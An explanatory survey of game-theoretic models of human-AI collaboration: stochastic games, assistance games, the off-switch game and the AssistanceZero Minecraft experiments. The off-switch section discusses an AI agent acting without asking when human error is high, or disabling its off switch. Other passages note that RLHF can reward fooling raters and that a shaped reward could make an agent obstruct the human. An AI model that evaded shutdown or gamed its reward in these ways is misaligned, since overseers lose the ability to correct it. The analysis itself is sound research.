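# Human-AI collaboration modelled as a stochastic game

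## What a stochastic game is and how an AI agent and a person can share one

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, is a mathematical model of two or more players who act repeatedly in a situation that their actions change. At each step, every player sees the current state and picks an action. The state and all the players' actions determine each player's payoff and the probabilities of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined the model for two players, where one wins exactly what the other loses. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Researchers have since applied it to advertising, pricing and fisheries, and it is the usual model for studying several learning programs in one environment.

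Work that a person shares with an AI agent has the same structure. Someone who supervises a software agent decides many times a day whether to check what the agent is about to do, and the agent either stops to ask or goes ahead. The result depends on both choices, and it affects later steps. A corrupted database, for example, is still corrupted at the next step, and both parties have to work from there. A stochastic game can represent both the second party and these lasting consequences. The modeller still has to choose the payoffs, and most of the disagreement in this field starts with that choice.

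### From one decision-maker to two

A stochastic game with only one player is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which describes one decision-maker facing chance. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ next, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. Discounting shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The process is called "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

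A policy π is a rule that says how the decision-maker acts in each situation, possibly by drawing an action at random. The value of a policy from state s is the total discounted reward that the decision-maker expects from there onward:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

A finite MDP has a policy that is optimal from every state and needs neither memory nor randomness. Both properties carry over only partly to games.

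The two-player version adds a second set of actions and a second reward function. With H for the human player and A for the AI agent, the game is the tuple

(S, Aᴴ, Aᴬ, P, Rᴴ, Rᴬ, γ).

In state s the human player picks h from Aᴴ while the AI agent picks a from Aᴬ, and neither sees the other's pick beforehand. The human player receives Rᴴ(s, h, a), the AI agent receives Rᴬ(s, h, a), and the game moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, h, a). A joint policy π = (πᴴ, πᴬ) contains one policy for each player. Under it each player i, whether H or A, has a value of its own:

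Vⁱ(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ Rⁱ(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, … from s₀ = s.

For calculation the recursive form is handier. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, state it for any number of players; for two it reads

Vⁱ(s) = E[ Rⁱ(s, h, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, h, a) Vⁱ(s′) ], summed over next states s′.

The value of a state to a player is its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. The other player's action affects both the payoff and the transition, so a partner can lower a player's immediate payoff or leave that player in a worse state.

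Authors fill in the tuple in very different ways. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025), the two players are cooks in Overcooked, a video game that researchers use to test teamwork. The state includes facts such as whether the counter is empty and whether the soup is ready, the actions move and handle ingredients, and both cooks receive the same reward. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), each player has only two actions. A pretrained AI agent either plays (goes ahead) or asks, while the human either trusts or oversees. The agent's proposed action goes through unless the agent asks and the human oversees. In that case, the human can replace the action or shut the system down, which puts the game permanently in an "off" state. The players have separate reward functions, and the human cannot override an agent that plays, so safety in this model depends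 on the agent's incentive to ask.

### How the two payoffs relate

These games fall into classes according to how Rᴴ and Rᴬ are related. If Rᴴ = −Rᴬ, the game is zero-sum, which fits chess but rarely collaboration. If Rᴴ = Rᴬ everywhere, it is a common-payoff game, or team game. In a general-sum game, the two payoffs can differ in any way. Zero-sum and common-payoff games are therefore special cases, though authors mostly use "general-sum" for games in which interests partly overlap.

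Between the team game and the unrestricted case lies the Markov potential game. It is a stochastic game in which any one player's gain from changing its policy equals the change in a single function Φ shared by all. In the notation of Overman and Bayati, for every state s, every player i and every fixed policy of the other player,

Vⁱ(s; πⁱ, other) − Vⁱ(s; π̃ⁱ, other) = Φ(s; πⁱ, other) − Φ(s; π̃ⁱ, other),

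where πⁱ and π̃ⁱ are any two policies of player i. Every team game qualifies, with the common value serving as Φ. The definition also admits players whose payoffs differ, as long as each player's value is Φ plus a term that only the other player's policy can move. When either player improves its own lot by switching policy, Φ rises by the same amount, so both are climbing one hill even if they stand at different heights. This is a stronger condition than it looks, and a modest cost on one side can break it, as a worked example will show.

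### Best responses, equilibria and commitment

If the AI agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, the human player can treat the agent as part of the environment, with its choices included in the transition probabilities and rewards. The human player then faces an MDP. *Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games* (2016) notes this in justifying its restriction to such policies. The solution of that MDP is a best response, a policy that gives a player the most it can get against the other player's fixed policy. To test whether a policy is optimal in an MDP, it is enough to check that departing from it once and then returning to it does not raise the value from any state.

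A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's. These policies can have memory, such as "cooperate until the partner once fails to, then sabotage everything". Such a threat can sustain an equilibrium even though it is non-credible, meaning that no player would want to carry it out. A Markov perfect equilibrium rules out these threats because its policies depend only on the current state and are best responses from every state, including states that play never reaches. Deng and colleagues, following Solan and Vieille, consider the absence of non-credible threats the concept's main attraction.

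Some authors use a fixed number of steps, H, instead of an endless discounted game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the game this way, with a separate rule for each step, so the number of steps left counts as part of the situation. Approximate equilibria are also common. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

A common-payoff game has a further standard, the team optimum, which is a joint policy with the highest value. A team optimum is always a Nash equilibrium, since a player who could gain by deviating would raise the common value above its maximum. Other Nash equilibria can have lower values, which matters a good deal when people and machines have not practised together.

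Nash equilibrium treats the players symmetrically. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a policy first, and the other, the follower, responds optimally. The leader anticipates this response and picks the policy that leads to the outcome it prefers. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) ties the leader's advantage to strict commitment, since a leader that might still change its policy can't steer the follower's response. Stackelberg equilibrium raises more problems in a stochastic game than in a single-step one. An optimal leader policy may not exist, and where it does, it may have to randomise, according to *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2024). Vorobeychik and Singh showed in 2012 that state-dependent Stackelberg policies do exist in team and potential games. *Convex-Concave Zero-sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (2024) contrasts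 this result with the general case, where such policies may not exist.

### Shapley's theorem and the general-sum case

Shapley's games have finitely many states and actions, two players with opposed payoffs, and a positive chance of ending at every step. That chance of ending keeps total payoffs finite. If M is the largest payoff in absolute terms and the game stops with probability at least q at each step, neither player's expected total gain or loss can exceed M/q. Discounting future payoffs also keeps the total finite, and Raghavan treats the two versions as equivalent in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*.

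Shapley proved that every such game has a value, an amount that one player can guarantee to win and the other can guarantee to lose no more than, and that both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) gives the proof in modern notation. It starts with a guessed value for each state. These guesses turn every state into a one-shot zero-sum matrix game, in which each entry is the immediate payoff plus the expected guess for the next state. Every such matrix game has a value, so solving them all gives a new list of guesses. If two different lists go through this procedure, the largest gap between the new lists is at most 1 − q times the largest gap between the old ones (or γ times, in the discounted version). Repeating the procedure therefore brings every starting list to the same limit, which gives the value of the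 game from each state. Each player's optimal mixes in the matrix games at this limit, used whenever the corresponding state occurs, form an optimal policy for the whole game.

Raghavan works through an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, matching choices give a payoff of 3 or 1 and the game stays there, while mismatched choices give 0 and move the game permanently to a second state where every payoff is 0. Starting from a guess of 0, the procedure gives 0.75, then 297/304 (about 0.977), then about 1.043, and converges to (−4 + 2√13)/3, or roughly 1.070. This limit is irrational although every number in the game's description is rational, so no finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on those numbers can reach it exactly.

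With two separate payoffs, the argument fails at its first step because a one-shot game that is not zero-sum can have several equilibria with different payoffs, which leaves no single number to carry back to the previous state. In 1964, Fink and Takahashi independently used another method to prove that every finite discounted stochastic game, with any number of players and any payoffs, has an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) states the result in that form. Both proofs use Kakutani's fixed point theorem, as *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) explains. The theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is unique.

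Deng and colleagues give a newer proof that is easier to picture. They start from any joint policy and compute, for every player, state and action, how much the player would gain by using that action once and then returning to its policy. They add each positive gain to the action's probability and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. This adjustment is a continuous map from joint policies to joint policies, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one joint policy unchanged. A joint policy is unchanged only if no player can gain from such a one-time switch in any state, which makes it a Markov perfect equilibrium.

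This existence result depends on the game being finite, because discounted games with infinitely many states can lack such an equilibrium. Levy offered two examples in 2013, but one was wrong. In 2015 he and McLennan published a corrigendum that explains the error and supplies a new example. *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (2024) lists both articles among its references. A finite model of shared work does have such an equilibrium, but its existence does not determine how many there are, which one the players will reach or how much computation it takes to find one.

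### What each player can see

So far both players have observed the full state, but real partners seldom do. When a single decision-maker faces a hidden state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The decision-maker receives signals, forms probabilities over the possible states and acts on those probabilities. When the members of a team share one payoff but observe different things, the problem is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. If their payoffs can also differ, it is a partially observable stochastic game. Fixing the other players' policies still reduces the game to a one-person problem, now with a hidden state. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), for example, fixes the policies of all the followers, which leaves a POMDP for the leader.

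Players may also differ in what they know about the game itself. A private type is a fact that one player knows and the other does not, such as the human player's preferences or how disruptive an interruption really is. *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2021) gives an example in which several payoff tables are possible, the follower knows which one applies, and the leader knows only the probability of each. Formally, a type is a fixed component of the state that only its owner observes, so private types are a special kind of partial observation. A separate term is useful because one player's actions can reveal their type to the other.

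An assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), combines a common payoff with a private type. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human player knows what it is, so the AI agent must infer it, largely from what the human player does. Although the players' interests coincide completely, a lack of information can still lead them to a poor outcome.

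### Working and Broken

A game with two states is small enough to solve by hand but contains most of the difficulties. An AI agent and a person share a job that is either Working or Broken. In Working, the agent asks for guidance or acts alone, and the person attends to the agent or ignores it. Both receive 3 if the agent asks and the person attends, and 2 if the agent acts alone and the person ignores it. In either case the job stays in Working. After any other combination, both receive 0 and the job moves to Broken with probability 0.5. In Broken, neither has a choice, both receive 0, and the job always returns to Working. The discount factor is 0.9.

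Consider the joint policy (ask, attend). It pays 3 at every step, so Working is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, and Broken, which delays everything by one step, is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. Let either player deviate once and then return to the policy. The deviation pays 0 now and leaves an even chance of Working or Broken:

0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 27) = 25.65.

That is less than 30, so neither player has a reason to deviate. Under (act, ignore), the reward is 2 at every step, so Working is worth 20 and Broken is worth 18. A single deviation gives 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 18) = 17.1, which is less than 20, so again neither player has a reason to deviate. The players have no choice to make in Broken, so neither can gain by deviating from either joint policy in any state. Both policies also depend only on the state, so they are Markov perfect equilibria.

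*Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) provides another way to check the result. It derives from Fink's work that a joint policy of this kind is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player can gain by switching to another fixed, non-random policy. Here, each player's only such alternative is to mismatch forever, which is worth 0.

The team optimum is (ask, attend), with a value of 30. Two players who have settled into (act, ignore) get a third less, and they can improve only by switching together, because if one switches alone, the mismatch lowers the value further. In a third equilibrium, the AI agent asks and the human player attends, each independently with a probability of about 0.415. Its value is about 9.9, lower than either of the others, because the players' choices often don't match.

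*NestRL* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to work with people who adapt, calls each equilibrium of a cooperative game a convention. It criticizes standard training methods because they often settle on one convention while the person may follow another. In this game, an AI agent that always asks earns nothing when paired with a human player who always ignores, though each follows its half of a good equilibrium.

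Now charge the human player 1.5 for each step of attending in Working. Nothing else changes. The AI agent still receives 3 from (ask, attend), but the human player now nets 1.5. The four joint policies that use the same action every time have these values from Working:

| Joint policy | Both players, no charge | AI agent, with charge | Human player, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask, attend | 30 | 30 | 15 |
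| ask, ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| act, attend | 0 | 0 | −10.3 |
| act, ignore | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Both (ask, attend) and (act, ignore) are still equilibria. At (ask, attend), a human player who ignores one question gets 0.9 × (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 13.5) = 12.825 instead of 15. At (act, ignore), a human player who attends once loses 1.5 and then gets the 17.1 computed above, for a total of 15.6 instead of 20. The AI agent's calculations are unchanged. But the players now rank the equilibria in opposite order. The human player gets 15 from (ask, attend) and 20 from (act, ignore), while the AI agent gets 30 and 20.

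The player that commits first gets the outcome it prefers. If the AI agent commits to asking, the human player's best response is to attend, and the AI agent receives 30. If the human player commits to ignoring, the AI agent's best response is to act, and the human player receives 20. No other commitment could give either player more, because the AI agent can receive at most 3 per step and the human player at most 2. The order of moves made no difference to a team that could agree on its optimum, but here moving first rather than second gains the AI agent 10 and the human player 5.

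With the charge, the game is also no longer a Markov potential game. A cycle of single-player moves through the table, starting from (ask, attend), demonstrates this. The AI agent switches to acting and loses 30, then the human player switches to ignoring and gains about 30.3. The AI agent goes back to asking and loses 20, and the human player goes back to attending and gains 15. Because the players are back where they started, the total change in a shared function Φ would have to be zero, but the gains sum to about −4.7. In a one-shot version of the same game, they sum to exactly zero (−3 + 3.5 − 2 + 1.5), and a potential does exist. There is no potential over many steps because the AI agent's policy affects how often the job is in Working, and hence how often the human player incurs the charge.

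Restricting attention to Markov perfect equilibria can also exclude useful compromises. Suppose the players alternate between (ask, attend) on even steps and (act, ignore) on odd ones, starting with (ask, attend). The AI agent gets about 25.3 and the human player about 17.4. This is a fair compromise between always playing (ask, attend), which gives them 30 and 15, and always playing (act, ignore), which gives them 20 each. Neither player gains by deviating alone, so turn-taking is a Nash equilibrium. It is not Markov perfect, because it depends on whether the step is even or odd, which is not part of the state. A modeller who wants the compromise has to add the step's parity to the state. The choice of what to include in the state can therefore determine which agreements are available to the players.

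### One reward, two rewards or a predicted person

Giving both players the same reward models them as a team. Biswas and colleagues do this for Overcooked, and in Working/Broken it means leaving out the charge. The target is then the team optimum, 30, and any shortfall is due to a failure of coordination or information. A shared reward is a natural choice when a designer builds the AI agent to serve the person, but it assumes that the person's effort either is no burden or is counted in the shared reward.

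Other models give the person and the AI agent separate rewards, as Overman and Bayati do. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) also gives them different decision rules. Its human players follow prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, while its AI agents maximise expected payoff. With separate rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for both players, so the modeller has to specify which equilibrium to expect or which player can commit. In the example, that choice changes the human player's value from 15 to 20.

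A third group does not assume that the person plays an equilibrium. The AI agent predicts what the person will do and plays a best response to that prediction, which turns the game back into a problem with one decision-maker. If the human player appears from records to attend at random half the time, asking is worth about 12.2 to the AI agent and acting about 8.2, so it should ask. If the human player attends only 30 per cent of the time, acting is worth about 12.3 and asking about 6.8. Asking is better above 41.5 per cent, and the AI agent can make this choice without modelling what the person wants. Other researchers keep a notion of equilibrium but weaken what it requires of people. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) bases its version partly on quantal response, a model of imperfect choice in which people are more likely, but not certain, to choose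 better actions. A fixed prediction can fail because, as *NestRL* points out, people adjust to the AI agent they work with. A human player who attended half the time last month may attend less once the AI agent has begun to act alone, and the old records would then no longer predict that player's behaviour accurately.

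## One team with one reward that only the person knows

People who want help from an AI agent often can't state exactly what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. One alternative is to let the AI agent work out the reward from what the person does. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), takes a record of someone's behaviour, assumes it is close to optimal, and computes which rewards would make it so.

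Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). First, an AI agent that adopted the reward it inferred from someone's morning routine would want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, IRL assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants help would instead explain the steps, point out the spare supplies and let the learner try.

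The assistance game deals with both flaws by making the person a second player. Formally, it adds a set Θ of possible reward parameters to a common-payoff stochastic game. At the start, chance draws a first state and a parameter θ from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human player sees θ, which stays fixed from then on. The reward that both players receive at each step is

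R(s, h, a; θ),

and each sees what the other did. The AI agent's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, because the human player's past actions are its evidence about θ. In a programming task, for example, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass.

In 2014 Fern, Natarajan, Judah and Tadepalli described a closely related model, the "hidden-goal MDP", in which an assistant helps a person whose goal it cannot observe. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits both papers with introducing assistance games. The 2014 model treats the person as part of the environment, so unlike the 2016 model, it cannot represent someone who acts differently because the AI agent is learning.

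Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, built a wider programme for AI safety on this idea. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates his three principles: the AI agent's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the assistance game, these correspond to the common reward, the hidden θ and the observable human actions.

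The common reward also gives the players a reason to teach and learn without any separate reward for doing so, and neither gains by misleading the other. A demonstration lowers the reward now but makes the AI agent more useful later. Both effects count toward the same total, so the human player teaches whenever the later gain is larger. The AI agent's reward depends on a θ it can't see, so it has a reason to watch, ask or wait whenever what it learns could improve its later actions.

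Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a language model into an assistant. Developers using RLHF train the model to produce responses that people rate highly, so a response that fools the rater scores as well as a good one. In an assistance game, fooling the human player does not raise the payoff, which depends on θ and not on the human player's opinion. RLHF also gives a model little reason to ask a clarifying question, since it usually scores single responses, whereas an AI agent that plans over a whole interaction can later make up for the reward it loses by asking.

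### Why the best demonstration is often not the best way to do the task

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that the most efficient way for a person to work can differ from the best way to teach an AI agent. The human player wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human player first makes two items in any combination. The AI agent watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

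If θ = 0.49, staples are worth slightly more. A human player who ignores the AI agent watching makes two staples, worth 1.02. An AI agent that expects efficient behaviour concludes only that θ is below one half, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human player instead makes one of each, worth 1, the AI agent infers that the human player is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is then 51, about 4.1 higher, even though the human player's own output is worth 0.02 less.

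The same sums give the range of θ over which the human player should make one of each. One of each leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is, and two staples lead to 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better than two staples once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the human player should make one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, which is the equilibrium that the paper reports. An efficient worker would make one of each only when θ is exactly one half. The average gain in this example is small, about 0.27 on a total of 69, because θ seldom falls in that range. The example establishes that efficient demonstrations can be suboptimal, but not how large the loss can be in general.

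A simulated navigation experiment compared two ways for a human player to demonstrate a reward to an AI agent, using 500 randomly drawn rewards. The simulated human steered through a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. Halfway through, the agent took over from a random position and used what it had learned about the rewards. It learned through a standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method, which assumes that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward. The expert demonstrator headed straight for the best area and stayed there. The instructive demonstrator chose its path by trading off the reward along the way against how closely the path's features matched those the agent would expect under the true reward parameters θ.

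In the illustrated example, the grid has two good areas. The AI agent learns little from the expert's path beyond where the better one is, while the instructive path visits both. An AI agent that starts somewhere else needs to know about both. Across the 500 rewards, the instructive demonstrations led to better results on all three measures, including the reward lost through not knowing θ, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance.

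In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied how efficient the AI agent expected the demonstrator to be. The loss was lowest at an intermediate setting, because an agent that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many rewards that have the same best path. No people took part, so the experiment shows what a good teacher would do, but not whether people teach this way.

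### One planner in place of two players

Finding the best pair of policies for an assistance game means solving a Dec-POMDP, because the players have different information. The general problem of solving Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, and the known methods take doubly exponential time. But in an assistance game the players' information differs in only one way, which is that the human player knows the reward and the AI agent doesn't, and the reward never changes.

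Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the AI agent and a rule for the human player. Since the human player's right action depends on θ, the rule covers every case, such as "if you want a sandwich, fetch bread; if you want soup, fetch tomatoes". When the human player acts, the coordinator discards every θ for which the rule prescribed a different action and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

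This leaves a single decision-maker facing a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, each a pair (s, θ). Every joint policy in the game has a counterpart in the POMDP with the same expected reward. Some optimal joint policy therefore depends only on the current state and the AI agent's probabilities for θ, so the players don't need to remember the history that led to those probabilities.

The number of hidden states remains manageable, but the coordinator's options grow exponentially with the number of possible rewards. A rule assigns one human action to each possible reward, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules. With 5 human actions and 10 possible rewards, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, rules. If the AI agent also has 5 actions, the coordinator has almost 49 million options at every step. Exact POMDP methods in turn take time exponential in the number of options.

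*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that avoids listing the rules. The method plans backwards from the last step, so each plan it evaluates for the AI agent already specifies how the agent would reply to each human action. Because these replies are fixed and the human player knows the state and θ, the method can choose the best human action for each θ separately, by computing what every action would lead to. With 10 possible rewards and 5 actions, this takes 50 values in a given state instead of 9.8 million rules. The paper proves that the resulting policy is still optimal.

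They tested the method on a cooking task in which the AI agent doesn't know which recipe the human player wants. With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11. With four, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the task with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Adding ingredients made the task harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, and the standard one had not finished after two hours.

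In the solutions, the human player teaches the AI agent what they want, although nobody programmed this behaviour. In one version, a sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The AI agent starts with meat. A human player who wants soup then adds tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. One who wants a sandwich waits for a turn, even though this makes no progress, because adding bread would fit both recipes and leave the AI agent unsure which to make. In this task, pairs trained on ordinary IRL failed to make the right dish up to half the time.

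The shortcut requires a human player who knows θ and the full state, and who takes into account how the AI agent will respond. The player need not be perfectly rational, but the planner needs a rule for how the values of actions translate into the player's choices. One such rule is Boltzmann rationality, a quantal response in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. In simulations with four recipes, teams made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time when the human player taught, even with some random error. When the human player worked efficiently without teaching, teams succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, or about 40 per cent with random error.

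It therefore matters whether real people teach. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background, and told them which AI agent expected them to teach and which merely observed. Across all tasks, the agent that expected teaching was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08), though it was clearly better with five recipes, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Several participants reported behaving the same way with both agents, and one said she always picked ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly. These results are encouraging for the theory, but the task lasted two turns, and Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

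### When the AI agent sets the lesson

In these examples the human player does most of the communicating. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives the AI agent a more active part. The players still share a reward that only the human player knows, but they now play a series of episodes. Each episode is a Stackelberg game with the AI agent as leader.

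The AI agent's choice of policy affects the MDP that the human player faces, and therefore what the human player's behaviour reveals about the reward. The paper's example is a maze in which the AI agent unlocks doors for a human player whose target it doesn't know. Suppose that the target is in one of three locked rooms and that walking has a small cost. If the AI agent unlocks one room and the human player stays put, the target could be in either of the others. If it unlocks two, any response identifies the target.

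More generally, each episode rules out every reward under which the human player's response would not have been optimal, so varied commitments rule out rewards faster than repeated observations of one situation. The authors conclude that the AI agent can learn the reward efficiently when its policies have a large effect on how the state changes. An AI agent with little influence gets much the same evidence each time. When the human player responds imperfectly, there may also be no single commitment that is best from every starting state.

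### The off switch

If an AI agent is uncertain about the reward and regards human actions as evidence, it may also have a reason to let a person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study this in *The Off-Switch Game*, where the AI agent is considering a single action whose value to the human player is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human player, who knows U, to let it proceed or switch it off. Both players receive the human player's payoff. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts this in the standard form for games of incomplete information, in which Nature first draws U and the AI agent knows only the probabilities.

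Suppose, for illustration, that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

A human player who always judges correctly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The AI agent does better by deferring even though it thinks the action is probably good. The paper proves more generally that, with a rational human player, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the AI agent assigns some probability to both a positive and a negative U.

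Now let the human player err at rate e, whichever way U falls. Good actions go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Deferring is worth more than 4 only while the error rate e is below one third. At an error rate of 20 per cent, deferring is worth 5.6. At 50 per cent it is worth 2, so the AI agent would act without asking.

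If the human player blocks good actions at rate e₁ and lets bad ones through at rate e₂, deferring is worth 8 − 8e₁ − 4e₂. With these numbers, blocking good actions lowers the value of deferring more than letting bad ones through at the same rate does, because most of the proposals are good. The AI agent gains nothing by deferring to a human player who blocks half of all good actions, even if that player also blocks every bad one. It also gains nothing by deferring to one who approves everything.

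A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human player who errs less when more is at stake. This player allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier choices. With the payoffs above and β = 10, the player blocks 27 per cent of good actions and allows 12 per cent of bad ones, and deferring is worth about 5.4. Deferring stops being worthwhile at a β of about 19, where the player blocks 37 per cent of good actions and allows 26 per cent of bad ones.

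The paper's example of someone who should not hold the switch is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. The AI agent's willingness to be stopped depends on how uncertain it is and how good the human player's judgement is. If it is certain of U, it has nothing to learn by asking, and any chance of human error is a reason not to ask. If it treats a press of the switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, it never strictly prefers to wait.

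Simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a designer who makes the AI agent more uncertain also makes it defer more but choose worse proposals. The game's value is highest when the agent's uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and extra uncertainty lowers that value more steeply when the agent has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human player's decision is the only source of information in the game. If the AI agent could learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out for itself, and then decide. The theorem also requires a human player who knows U, and an AI agent with private information of its own may behave differently.

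### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, the practical objection to assistance games was that nobody could solve a large one. Earlier work had used small grids with around ten possible rewards or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The human player sees a blueprint of a house, and the AI agent has to help build it without seeing the blueprint. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The AI agent has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. Placing or breaking a block correctly adds 1 to the players' shared reward, and doing so wrongly subtracts 1.

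The paper fixed a model of the human player and trained the AI agent to play a best response to it, instead of searching for the best pair of policies. Shah and colleagues had shown in 2020 that this, too, is a POMDP, with θ as the hidden part of the state. It avoids the coordinator's millions of rules because the human player's policy is already fixed. The drawback is that the simulated human player never learns to teach this particular AI agent, so any teaching has to be in the model already.

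Their first attempt used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. The resulting assistant built none of the house, probably because most blocks it places early in training are wrong and lose it a point, so it learns to do nothing before it learns to guess the design. Rewarding the AI agent only for its own blocks, and adding a signal for correct placement, raised its share of the house to 7 per cent. They warn that an AI agent with such a reward could gain by keeping the human player from placing blocks, so it is no longer playing an assistance game.

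AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human player will do next. It also suggests actions and estimates their value. A tree search then uses these outputs to simulate possible continuations and pick an action, and the network trains on the results. The method extends AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go in a similar way but with known rules and rewards. With the same simulated human player, the AssistanceZero agent built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human player's actions from 200 to 158.

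How well an assistant worked depended a good deal on the human model it trained with. Simulated players that maximised reward predicted real people badly and built far too fast. One trained with PPO finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, against 25 per cent for people. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning was the best compromise. Assistants trained with it worked well with other simulated players, while those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst.

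The paper used that compromise model to compare AssistanceZero with two methods that resemble language model training. "Pretraining" taught an AI agent to predict human actions, much as a code-completion tool does. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then taught it to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
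| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison did not include a full RLHF assistant. The paper argues that RLHF doesn't transfer easily to a task in which single actions, such as a step to the left, are hard to rate. The results therefore show an advantage only over imitation, and the case for an advantage over RLHF is still theoretical.

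Sixteen people then each built the same house, after a practice round, under four conditions: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order varied, and participants didn't know which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of SFT at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections: when someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it went on to break others like them. The sample is small and the task is a single game, but this is direct evidence that an AI agent that does not know the shared reward can help people it did not train with.

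### The shared prior and the shared reward

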